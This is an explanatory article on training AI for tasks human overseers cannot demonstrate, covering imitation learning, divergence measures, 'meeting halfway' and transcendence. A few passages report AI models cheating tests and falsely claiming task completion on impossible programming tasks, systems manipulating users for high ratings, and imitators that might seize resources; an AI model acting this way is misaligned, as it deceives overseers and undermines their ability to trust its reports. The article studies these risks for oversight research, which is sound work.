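# Training AI on tasks its human overseer cannot demonstrate

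## What it means that the overseer cannot demonstrate a task

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Most of its methods work through training. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They give a learning program a training signal, which is information about how good its behaviour is, and the program changes to improve that signal. The overseer is the person whose intentions the system should serve and who supplies or arranges the signal (early writing on the subject uses "operator"). Much of machine learning assumes that the overseer can demonstrate the task. Difficulties begin when the overseer wants the system to do a task that the overseer cannot do.

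### Where a training signal comes from

The training signal can be a demonstration, a judgement or a measured result. A demonstration is a record of a person performing the task, which the system learns to copy. This is called imitation learning. For example, a system trained on a hundred hours of camera recordings of someone driving learns to turn the wheel when the driver did. A judgement is a person's verdict on something the system has already done, such as which of two attempts was better. A measured result, such as the final score of a game or the number of tests a piece of software passes, comes from a computer or from the world without anyone inspecting each attempt.

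Verdicts and scores tell a learner how well it did but not what to do, so it has to find good behaviour by trial and error. Training a system this way to obtain a high score, called the reward, is reinforcement learning. It takes far more attempts than a person could watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this with a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a person would judge a piece of behaviour. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model's predictions were used for the rest. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations indirectly, by inferring the goal behind someone's behaviour and then training a system to pursue it, but it still needs somebody who can perform the task reasonably well.

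Many AI systems learn by imitating people, even when their training isn't called imitation. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that image recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He worried that such methods might "simply stop working" when extended to harder tasks, and that developers would then replace them with something else. He was less worried that the methods would become dangerous.

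*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where their training signal could come from. The signal is algorithmic if a program can score the behaviour or generate correct examples of it, and human if a person can demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Tasks for which neither source is adequate are "beyond human". The rows of the paper's table separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which the learner receives questions together with the right answers.

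| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Most machine learning in 2018 fell into two of these six cells: image classification and similar tasks, and game-playing with a programmed score. The three researchers knew of no general method for the right-hand column. They proposed iterated amplification as a candidate, which trains a system on the answers a human gives with help from copies of that system, then repeats the process with the improved copies. Without a method, they wrote, developers tend to pick a short-term stand-in. For example, reported user satisfaction is easy to collect and roughly tracks long-term benefit to society, but only until a system that maximises it learns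 to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey systems that learn mathematics and programming from automatic checks, and others that learn open-ended tasks from reward models. They note that a reward model's score is still a proxy for what people want, and that human evaluation becomes more expensive as the model's reasoning gets longer. When a task approaches the limit of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors.

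### Four reasons a person cannot demonstrate

People fail to demonstrate tasks for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes an overseer cannot demonstrate a task because the robot's body is too different from a person's. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. An onlooker may have a clear idea of how it should walk but be unable to control it well enough to make it walk. Other tasks require control that is too fast for a person. Someone who can see at once whether a drone is hovering steadily could never issue motor corrections fast enough to keep it steady.

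A person may instead lack skill. A weak player of the board game Go knows the rules, wants to win, and has the same information about the position as the strongest program, but still cannot show anyone how to beat a strong opponent.

An overseer may also be unable to demonstrate a task because they lack the knowledge it requires. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) imagines a language model trained on plenty of English and plenty of Klingon, with no text that exists in both languages and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in each and plausibly has what it needs to translate between them, but the overseer knows no Klingon. Practice might help the Go player, but it would not help this overseer, who has nobody to practise with. If the model offers two English versions of a Klingon sentence, the overseer has no grounds for preferring either.

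Finally, the task may be too large for one person to take in. The 2018 paper gives the example of managing the security of a big computer network. A competent engineer might understand any single machine on the network, but no one can absorb everything the whole network reports, so no one can say what the right response would be.

Tasks that are too large to demonstrate need different treatment from tasks the overseer doesn't know how to do. A large task may be divisible, since the engineer can inspect one machine at a time. Dividing a Klingon text into phrases doesn't help an overseer who can't read Klingon, and working out what one word means requires knowing the words around it. Having the wrong body for a task is the least serious of the four obstacles, because the overseer can still judge a performance just as well by watching it.

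The first of these obstacles to appear in current AI development is the size of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The paper argues that the volume of this work will overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece exceeds what an expert could understand, and it quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Difficulty is becoming an obstacle in some areas too. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes machine-written mathematics papers that even experts could not follow.

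*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses more on judgement than on volume. It distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. People can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, without being able to define exactly what makes it one. The troublesome tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what safety tests imply about how an AI system would behave in situations too dangerous to test. On these tasks, a human reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Training on that approval makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

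Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on programming tasks with no possible solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Because the testers knew that every claim of success had to be false, these figures show how readily a system will fake success, but they don't estimate how much reviewers miss on ordinary work. Methods that help people supervise systems whose work they could not evaluate unaided are called scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

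### What the overseer can still do

The 2018 table puts demonstrating and judging in the same column, although a person can often do one without the other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) separates them and adds harder cases. Its steps, together with the long-run feedback discussed in the paper that contains the table, give five levels of what the overseer can still do.

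1. The overseer can perform the task. Demonstrations are available, and imitation can work.
2. The overseer cannot perform it but recognises success on sight. Few people can do a backflip, and nearly everyone can tell whether a simulated robot has just done one.
3. The overseer can check the work only with help, for instance from a person or system that points out a flaw too subtle to notice unaided.
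4. The overseer cannot assess the work itself, even with help, but can see how things turn out. A voter who has no view on the central bank's models can read the growth figures some years later.
5. The overseer can do none of these things.

Irving and colleagues compare the first two levels with two classes of problem in computer science. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Filling in a large sudoku grid may take a very long time, but checking a completed one takes almost none. If tasks in general resemble sudoku, an overseer who judges work instead of demonstrating it can oversee many more tasks. Irving and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, and human judges make mistakes that a sudoku checker does not. At the third level, a flaw that someone points out to the overseer may be spurious,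 and the overseer may need help to see that too.

The list runs roughly from more control to less, but the order is not strict, since an overseer may be able both to judge how a task is performed and to see its outcome. An outcome that takes years to appear is also of little use for training a system that learns from thousands of attempts. Different parts of a task can fall at different levels, as an ordinary piece of translation shows.

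### The Portuguese contract

Suppose an overseer who can't read Portuguese wants an English translation of a contract from a Brazilian supplier. An AI system trained on a large amount of text in both languages, including legal text, produces one. The overseer will use the translation to decide whether to sign.

One clause says that the supplier keeps the deposit in the event of *resolução*. In Brazilian contracts, the word means termination because someone has broken the agreement. Brazil Counsel's *The Myriad of Ways to Terminate a Contract* warns that it has nothing to do with the English "resolution". A system might still write "in the event of resolution, the supplier keeps the deposit". This reads as natural English, and a reader would probably think it refers to settling a dispute.

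Brazilian lawyers use another word, *resilição*, for ending a contract that nobody has broken. Translating both words as "termination" can be a subtler mistake, because the result reads even more smoothly. According to TransLegal's *Comparative law notes*, "terminate" is a good enough translation of the verb *resolver* in most contexts. But if this contract lets the supplier keep the deposit in only one of the two cases, the English version loses that difference and contains no awkward phrase to make the overseer suspicious.

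Translation specialists distinguish fluency, or how well formed the output is, from adequacy, or how much of the original's meaning it carries. The overseer can judge the fluency of English without any training, but fluency is no evidence of adequacy, which is what the overseer wants.

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what readers notice with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor saw short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty, rated the translations, and picked which of two pictures matched the message. For example, one message about stepping on letters and signs in many languages was mistranslated as an instruction to write them. The right picture showed lettering on a floor, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall. Visitors with a high level of Spanish noticed every type of error.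 Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but missed the changes of meaning. The 63 visitors with no Spanish noticed none of the errors, including the clumsy English that native speakers had caught when the researchers were preparing the material. This group is small and the messages were short and low-stakes, so the result does not transfer directly to someone reading a contract carefully. But it suggests that people who cannot read the original may hesitate to trust their own judgment, even about faults they are competent to spot.

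Even an overseer who can read the original cannot always judge a translation of it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, an English text next to a version that had supposedly been translated into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that favoured easy reading, and others saw one that a researcher had revised to keep more of the content. With simple stories, the more faithful version scored 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius, the gap was a statistically insignificant 0.02 points, although the faithful version had kept far more of the original's words. These results call for some caution because the experiment used only two texts of each kind and tested the two versions in separate periods. A dense contract is probably more like the Marcus Aurelius passages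 than the stories.

The overseer of the contract translation is therefore at several levels at once. They cannot do the task themselves, and they can judge whether the English reads well but not whether it is accurate. Checking with help looks promising for a single word, since a legal dictionary or a second system that flags "resolution" would expose the cruder error. It looks less promising for a long document in which any word might be the one that matters. An outcome becomes visible if the parties fall out and a court reads the Portuguese, but the deposit may be gone by then. Most clauses never reach a court, and when the mistake is in one of those, an overseer without trustworthy help is at the lowest level on the list.

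The overseer of the Portuguese translation could solve the problem by hiring a bilingual lawyer. The availability of such lawyers also makes the case useful to researchers, who can train the system without giving the overseer a lawyer's help, then bring one in to check whether it translated faithfully. Christiano doubts that hiring better-informed people will work in general. Most of what a language model has learned came from people, but he expects later systems to gain knowledge that no human has, by searching through plans and finding out what works.

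## Why copying fails when human and machine have different abilities

### The safety case for imitation

An AI system that only copies its overseer should never do anything its overseer would not do. In *Against mimicry*, an early essay on the Arbital website, Christiano calls such a system a copycat. It predicts what its overseer would do in a given situation and then does that. It will not plot to seize power unless its overseer would do the same in its place. Copying therefore rules out most possible catastrophes without anyone having to list them in advance.

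Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitation learner is very unlikely to take control and then let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did so would accept everyone's death. A system that behaved this way would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas an advanced imitation learner is likely to copy people well.

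One of the six opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer comes from David Krueger, who observed that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal the way a person would". Learning programs tend to favour simple explanations of their data, so an imitator might learn the simpler rule from some human actions. It would then pursue the goal in the best way available when it later met a similar situation. For a powerful system, the best way to achieve almost any goal might begin with taking control of the world's resources.

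Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler rule does not fit the data. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. A system clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to tell human planning from perfect planning. If people happened to make only the best possible choices in a few situations, the learner would need a model that plans perfectly in those situations and like a person in most others, and such a model is no longer simple.

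The reply is convincing for a learner that is already accurate, but less so for one partway through training, which might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. The original argument also has a gap. One reason no person has taken over the world is that none could, so the human record is weak evidence of what a copy with much greater abilities would do. The safety case is therefore strongest when the copy resembles the person in abilities as well as habits.

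Imitators also make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to a situation the demonstrator would never have got into. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. These requests quickly become rarer as the imitator learns. The aim is for events to unfold much as they would if the demonstrator were always acting. But asking the demonstrator only helps if the machine can carry out the answer.

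### Two ways for copying to fail

When the human cannot perform the task, as with the Portuguese contract, the AI has no demonstration to copy. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Imitators that outperform their source usually do so by executing the same actions faster and more reliably. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise finds no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the ability of the people imitated.

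Copying can also fail when the human performs the task well but the machine cannot do it the same way. Even a machine that is far better than people at many things may be unable to match them at others, which is easy to overlook in discussions of very capable AI.

Something similar happens when one language model learns from another. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained small models on worked solutions written by stronger ones. Models with up to three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning and did better with shorter, simpler ones. How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the effect exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect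 the conditions in which people use such models.

### The robot that learns to fail

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

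The human overseer never stacks the blocks slowly but wants the robot to. Suppose the robot fails in a fraction *q* of its trials and stacks the blocks slowly in the rest. The value of *q* that makes the robot the best copy of the overseer depends on how its designers measure similarity.

They might choose the robot most likely to do the same thing as the person on any given trial. Failing is the only thing both of them do. The person fails with probability 0.05 and the robot with probability *q*, so the chance of a match is 0.05*q*. This chance is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails (*q* = 1), and it falls to zero when the robot always succeeds.

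Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *P* and *Q* each assign a probability to every outcome *x*, the divergence from *P* to *Q* is

D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all the outcomes that *P* can produce. It is zero if the two sets are identical and infinite if *P* sometimes produces an outcome that *Q* never does. The order matters, so there are two divergences to calculate.

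If the person is *P*, the term for quick success is 0.95 log₂ (0.95/0), which is infinite. The robot never stacks quickly, so the KL divergence is infinite whatever the value of *q* and can't be used to choose between robots. If the robot is *P*, any chance of slow success makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. The divergence is finite only for a robot that always fails, where it is log₂ (1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Christiano says that always failing minimises the KL divergence without specifying the order, but his claim holds only when the robot is *P*.

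Researchers use methods that correspond to each order. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), the person comes first in behavioural cloning, which trains a system to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation. A robot trained this way would probably attempt the person's quick movements and knock the tower over. The machine comes first in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes why many researchers prefer this second order. Putting the person first tends to produce an average of the different things the person does, which can be dangerous. Putting the machine first keeps the machine close to things the person really does, though with less variety. In the block example, this supposedly safer order selects a robot that always fails.

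The designers could instead train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the person's trials from the robot's. The best copy would be the robot that is hardest to detect. Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of trials from each. A quick success must be the person's and a slow one the robot's, but a collapse could be either's. If the robot fails at least as often as the person, the classifier can do no better than attribute every collapse to the robot. It is then wrong only about the person's failures, which make up 2.5% of all trials. Its accuracy is 97.5% whether the robot fails 5% of the time or every time, so accuracy alone does not favour the robot that always fails.

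In practice, training usually uses the classifier's confidence as well as its final answer. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) shows that generative adversarial imitation learning, a well-known method that uses a classifier, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences of the two sets of probabilities from their equal mixture. It is zero for identical behaviour and one bit for behaviour that never overlaps. For the block-stacking robot, the divergence falls steadily as *q* rises, so the best copy is again a robot that always fails.

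| Robot's failure rate | Chance of a match | KL, person first | KL, robot first | Classifier's accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 100% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.25% | Infinite | Infinite | 97.5% | 0.95 bits |
| 100% | 5% | Infinite | 4.3 bits | 97.5% | 0.855 bits |

A few slow demonstrations would hardly change this. Suppose the person stacked slowly once and failed fifty times in every thousand trials. The robot-first KL divergence would then be smallest for a robot that also stacked slowly once for every fifty failures, which means failing about 98% of the time.

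*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar mismatch in a simulation where the learner had to move a point from one place to another without exceeding a speed limit. Ten of its demonstrations were slow enough to copy, and ten followed nearly the same path too fast. Ordinary classifier-based imitation reached the goal in only 15% of trials. The researchers then added a second model, trained on the learner's own movements, and gave less weight to demonstrations that did not resemble those movements, which raised the success rate to 90%.

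This remedy works only if some demonstrations are both successful and possible for the machine, as half of them were here. It would not help Christiano's robot, because the only human trials that the robot can reproduce are the failures, and giving more weight to reproducible trials would train it to fail.

### What happens to the guarantee

When the robot cannot reproduce the person's behaviour, nobody can guarantee that it will do only what the person would do. Its behaviour depends on how its training approximates a target it can't reach. The overseer wouldn't want that guarantee anyway, because it would rule out stacking the blocks slowly.

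One response is to compare only the features that matter. If the designers ignored time, a robot that stacked slowly in 95% of trials and failed in 5% would count as a perfect copy. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* suggests several ways of scoring such a copy, but warns that a system may be acting dangerously wherever it differs from what a person would do. The designers also have to decide which features are safe to ignore. They could ignore time when the robot is stacking toy blocks, but not when it is catching a falling glass.

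Christiano's fallback was maximisation. The robot could pursue a goal inferred from the person's behaviour, or it could seek a high score from a rater who judges how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible, but he still hoped to fix direct imitation because maximisation has its own dangers.

Developers often combine imitation with reward training. They train a system to obtain a high reward and penalise it for moving too far, in KL divergence, from a model that only predicts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that all the leading language models of the time worked this way. It shows that the penalty does not reliably control an advanced system, even if the predictive model imitates someone trustworthy. The safety case for imitation therefore doesn't automatically cover a system that starts as an imitator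 and is then trained for reward.

### How closely an apprentice should copy

An apprentice can learn what an expert is trying to do without copying every movement. Similarly, in apprenticeship learning, a person conveys a goal to an AI by demonstrating how to achieve it. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano distinguishes a liberal version from a conservative one.

A liberal learner tries to work out the expert's goals and then pursues them, perhaps by very different means. With the blocks, it might conclude that the person wants a standing tower and would accept a slow one. To conclude this, it needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and a model of the expert's limitations. Otherwise it could infer that the person meant the tower to collapse 5% of the time.

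A conservative learner has to do at least as well as the expert according to every preference in some large class, rather than according to one theory of the expert's goals. It therefore has to imitate closely, because almost any departure from the expert's behaviour looks worse by some preference in the class. Suppose one preference counts only towers that are standing within five seconds. The person satisfies it 95% of the time, and a robot that stacks slowly never does. A robot that always fails does worse than the person by any preference for standing towers. If the class includes the five-second preference, no policy available to the robot meets this standard.

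Removing that preference from the class would let the robot stack slowly, but someone would first have to know that speed is unimportant. Christiano was not willing to rely on inferred values to judge behaviour very different from the expert's. He therefore concluded that a person must be able to do a task "in substantially the same way" before the AI system does it. This requirement limits what the system can achieve, but it also makes the method conservative, because the person has already shown that this way of doing the task is acceptable.

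To make close copying practical to train, Christiano builds on a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In this method, a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner trains to be mistaken for the expert. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the learner must be roughly as good as the expert by every measure of quality that the classifier can recognise. But the method assumes that the learner is able to match the expert.

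### Meeting halfway

If the machine cannot copy the human, the human can change how they do the task. Christiano describes a procedure for this in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The human and the machine both attempt the task, and a classifier labels each attempt as human or machine. Training rewards the machine when the classifier mistakes its attempt for the human's. The human must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to make their work look like the machine's.

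In the block-stacking example, the classifier would soon learn that a tower finished in three seconds was built by the person. Once the person noticed this, they could slow down to ten seconds, which would give the robot something useful to copy. If the person still failed 5% of the time, a robot that matched their speed and failure rate would have zero divergence under both KL measures and Jensen–Shannon.

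Sometimes the person has to change what they do rather than how fast they do it. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives the example of a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. A classifier trained to tell them apart learns that anyone who collects a star is human. A learner trained to pass as human under this rule chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. But a player who inspects the classifier can find the rule and stop collecting stars. The designers then train a new classifier, which has to rely on some other difference, and the player adapts again.

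The procedure keeps much of the safety of imitation. Both AI systems are trained only to do well at the guessing game, not to bring about any result in the world. Only the person decides how to do the task. Since the person is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a classifier that can recognise one will take it as evidence that the machine acted, so the learner does better by avoiding one.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, gave people a hand-held gripper for demonstrating tasks to a robot. The handle vibrated whenever they exceeded the robot's limits on speed or position, and afterwards they saw a picture of their movement, coloured to show how well the robot could reproduce it. In tests with 15 participants on two tasks, the full method improved imitation by a factor of more than 3.2 compared with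 learning without the feedback. In this case, the robot's limits were simple enough to convey by vibration.

In harder cases, the person would need to understand what the classifier has learned. If it uses a short list of weighted features, they may be able to read the weights. If it is a large neural network, they would need explanations of its judgements or would have to discover its rules by trial and error. Even then, finding a way to do the task within the machine's limits could be much harder than just doing the task.

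The procedure fails completely if the person and the machine have no method in common. Christiano imagines a person who can only walk and a machine that can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but a classifier can always tell them apart, and neither can adopt the other's way of moving. More generally, the procedure fails if the classifier can sort the successful ways of doing a task into a human group and a machine group, and neither the person nor the machine can learn any method from the other's group. The procedure can teach only abilities that the two share, which may be much weaker than those of either alone.

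### Why Christiano treats the failures as one problem

Getting beyond the intersection of human and machine abilities, Christiano writes, is "structurally equivalent to achieving superhuman performance". A human demonstration is useful to an imitator only if it succeeds at the task and uses a method the machine can follow. No useful demonstration exists if the human cannot do the task, or if the human can do it but the machine needs a method that no human can use. A person who can cross a room only by walking cannot demonstrate crawling across it, just as a weak Go player cannot demonstrate a win against a champion.

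In both cases, Christiano therefore proposes using AI assistants to extend what the human can demonstrate. In the video game, for example, a player who cannot move like the machine could tell an assistant to "move to point X" and let it produce the movement.

The equivalence applies only to demonstrations, since someone who can't crawl can still judge whether the machine has crossed the room. The two failures may also change differently as AI improves. A better robot might eventually stack the blocks in three seconds and copy the person without trouble. But better machines don't by themselves help a person demonstrate a task beyond human ability, and they make it more likely that someone will want such a task done.

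## How a learner can do better than the people it learned from

A system that perfectly copies one person performs only as well as that person. A learner can outperform its demonstrators by combining what it learns from many people who make different mistakes, or by inferring what they were trying to do and doing it better.

### Pooling people whose mistakes differ

Suppose five chess players study the same position, and each has a 60% chance of finding the right move. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them find it is

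10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68.

A majority vote therefore finds the right move 68% of the time, more often than any single voter does. With 101 such players, it would find the right move about 98% of the time.

If all five players always make the same mistakes, their vote is no better than one player's choice, and the figure goes back to 60%. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a third of positions are so easy that everyone finds the right move, and in the rest each player finds it only 40% of the time. Each player still averages 60%, but the majority is right only about 54% of the time because it usually chooses a wrong move in the hard positions.

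Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied whether a model trained to imitate people can gain from this kind of vote. Suppose that experts *f*₁ to *f*ₖ produce the training data, and that *R*(*f*) is the average score that *f* obtains on a test. The trained model *f̂* achieves transcendence if

*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ),

which means that it has to beat the best of the experts, not just the average one.

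A model trained only to imitate experts cannot outperform the best of them if they all contribute equally in every situation. A model that fits the data perfectly chooses each answer as often as the experts did on average. Its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

The gain comes from lowering a setting called the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its more likely answers. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it learned from its training data. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the most probable move, which is the one that would win a vote among the experts.

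This can work even with a single expert. If the expert usually plays the best move but sometimes plays one at random, the random moves are scattered and the best move remains the most common. A low temperature then removes the errors, but it doesn't help with a habitual mistake, because the mistake is the most common move.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the website Lichess. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data contained only the written moves and the results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated each model by playing it 300 times against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

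At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the first model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

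The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. The researchers suggest that its training data were not varied enough. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random errors. Consistent with this explanation, they found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, but they compared only three datasets and did not vary diversity separately from skill. The results would also fit the simpler explanation that a small model playing without a board reaches its limit at around 1500 whoever it learns from.

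Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Finding the right expert and combining what experts know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of transcendence, in which a model does better than the people it learned from. In skill denoising, the model removes scattered errors. In skill selection, it answers each question like the person who knows most about it. In skill generalisation, it combines things that different people know.

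To test all three, the researchers invented many facts about fictional entities, so that no model could have learned them beforehand. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs containing the facts they believed, and the researchers trained a language model on those paragraphs.

In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. The model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly. On almost every question, most of the experts were wrong, but typically about 20 agreed on the right answer while the others were divided among many wrong ones.

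Skill selection can work even when errors aren't scattered, and it doesn't require sampling at a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time on an even mix of the two. If both write equally about both subjects, a model that imitates them is also right 60% of the time. But if each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model mostly answers legal questions like the lawyer and gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of them right. The same is true for cryptography.

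Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts *a* and *b*, this kind of gain requires

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0,

where *r* is how well each expert does on a question, *g* is the share of the writing on that question that comes from each expert, and E is the average over all the questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. In the researchers' test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

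Combining knowledge from different experts proved harder. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but neither could get from the book to its author's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that single experts did know. The model answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for guessing from which names and relations tend to occur together. More varied phrasing raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, but Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each written step.

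The taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", which would mean acquiring an ability that is not in the data. Combination comes closest, since no expert knew the answers, but the experts had still supplied every component.

### When demonstrators share their mistakes

The independence of errors is easiest to measure in AI models, which can all answer the same large set of questions. The results don't transfer directly to groups of people, but they are still relevant because the arithmetic of voting is the same and developers often train one model on the output of others.

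*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among those with the same developer or underlying design. If this pattern continues, pooling models will help least when the models are strongest.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed many correct answers that individual models had given. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that no method that picks one model's answer to each question can exceed this last figure.

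Weighting the votes may not solve the problem either. *Hidden Clones* (2026) pooled 17 models that answer questions about pictures, and a weighted vote scored 86.7%, only 0.4 points above the best single model. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, and the weighted vote got all of these wrong. Five of the 17 models came from the same family and tended to make the same errors.

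Collecting more votes of the same kind does not help either. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when one model answers repeatedly and a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that voting picks the right one falls to zero as the number of answers grows. If different models' errors are perfectly correlated, even an unlimited number of models does no better than one, according to *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026).

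People share mistakes, often because they learned from the same teachers or find the same things confusing. If a group of chess players all fall for the same trap, choosing the move most of them would play doesn't help. But a learner that knew they were trying to win might see that they should have avoided the trap.

### Inferring the goal behind a poor performance

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that kind of goal. It represents the goal as a reward function, which scores each situation by how desirable it is, and looks for one that would explain the demonstrations. If it finds the right one, a system trained on that function is not limited to the demonstrator's level.

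In practice, the usual versions of the method stay close to that level. They look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. Many allow for error by assuming that people choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*value*), so better actions are more likely but worse ones are possible. This accounts for occasional mistakes, but someone who keeps making the same mistake will appear to want the result. A driver who always brakes too late, for example, will seem to enjoy braking late.

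### Learning from ranked attempts

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) avoided this problem by looking for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Its method, T-REX, has three steps.

1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. The demonstrations can all be poor.
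2. A neural network learns to give each situation a reward, so that the total is higher for the better demonstration in each pair. If two demonstrations have totals *S*₁ and *S*₂, the network's predicted probability that the second is better is exp(*S*₂) / [exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂)]. With totals of 1 and 2, this is 73%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the ranking as well as possible.
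3. A system trains by reinforcement learning to obtain a high total from the network.

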